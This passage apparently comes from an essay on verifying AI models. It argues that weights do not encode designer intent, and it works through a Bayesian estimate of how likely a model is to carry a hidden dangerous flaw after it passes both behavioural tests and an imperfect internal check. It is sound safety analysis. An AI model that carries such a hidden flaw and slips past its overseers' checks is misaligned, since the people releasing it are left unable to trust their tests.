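The remark is too strong if it means that the weights contain no answer. The weights determine what the network does on every input, and a tester who has them can calculate any output or remove any neuron to see its effect. But they don't determine a single correct description of each part's function, and they can't contain the designer's intention. One designer might want a model to refuse harmful requests and another might want it to refuse requests that mention weapons, and both could end up with the same weights. Whether the model is what its designer wanted therefore depends partly on an intention that someone has to specify separately.

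So Watanabe's point counts against simple inspection of the weights as well as output testing. It counts less against experiments on a model's parts, provided researchers check what each part does in that model rather than assume it has the same role as in another.

### Disagreements about facts and about standards

Several of these disagreements are about facts, so better experiments could change people's minds. They concern how often models that pass the same tests have internal differences that matter outside those tests, whether internal measurements can predict these differences, and whether anyone can understand a large model well enough to rule out dangerous differences.

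But two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether to release a model. Suppose they both think that one in 200 models that pass the usual tests has a dangerous hidden flaw. An internal check detects 60% of the flawed models and wrongly raises an alarm for 10% of the sound ones. If a model passes this check too, the probability that it is flawed is

$$\frac{0.005 \times 0.4}{0.005 \times 0.4 + 0.995 \times 0.9} \approx 0.0022,$$

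or about one in 450.

Someone who would accept a risk of one in 100 doesn't need the internal check, because the ordinary tests were enough. Someone who would accept one in 400 would release the model only with the check, and someone who insists on one in 10,000 would refuse even then. The position paper begins with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that we should be "quite sure" of the purpose we put into a machine. How sure we need to be depends on what the machine can do and whether people could undo the harm. It might be reasonable to accept a risk of one in 100 for a model that drafts emails for a person to check, and unreasonable to accept one in 10,000 for the same model running a power grid.
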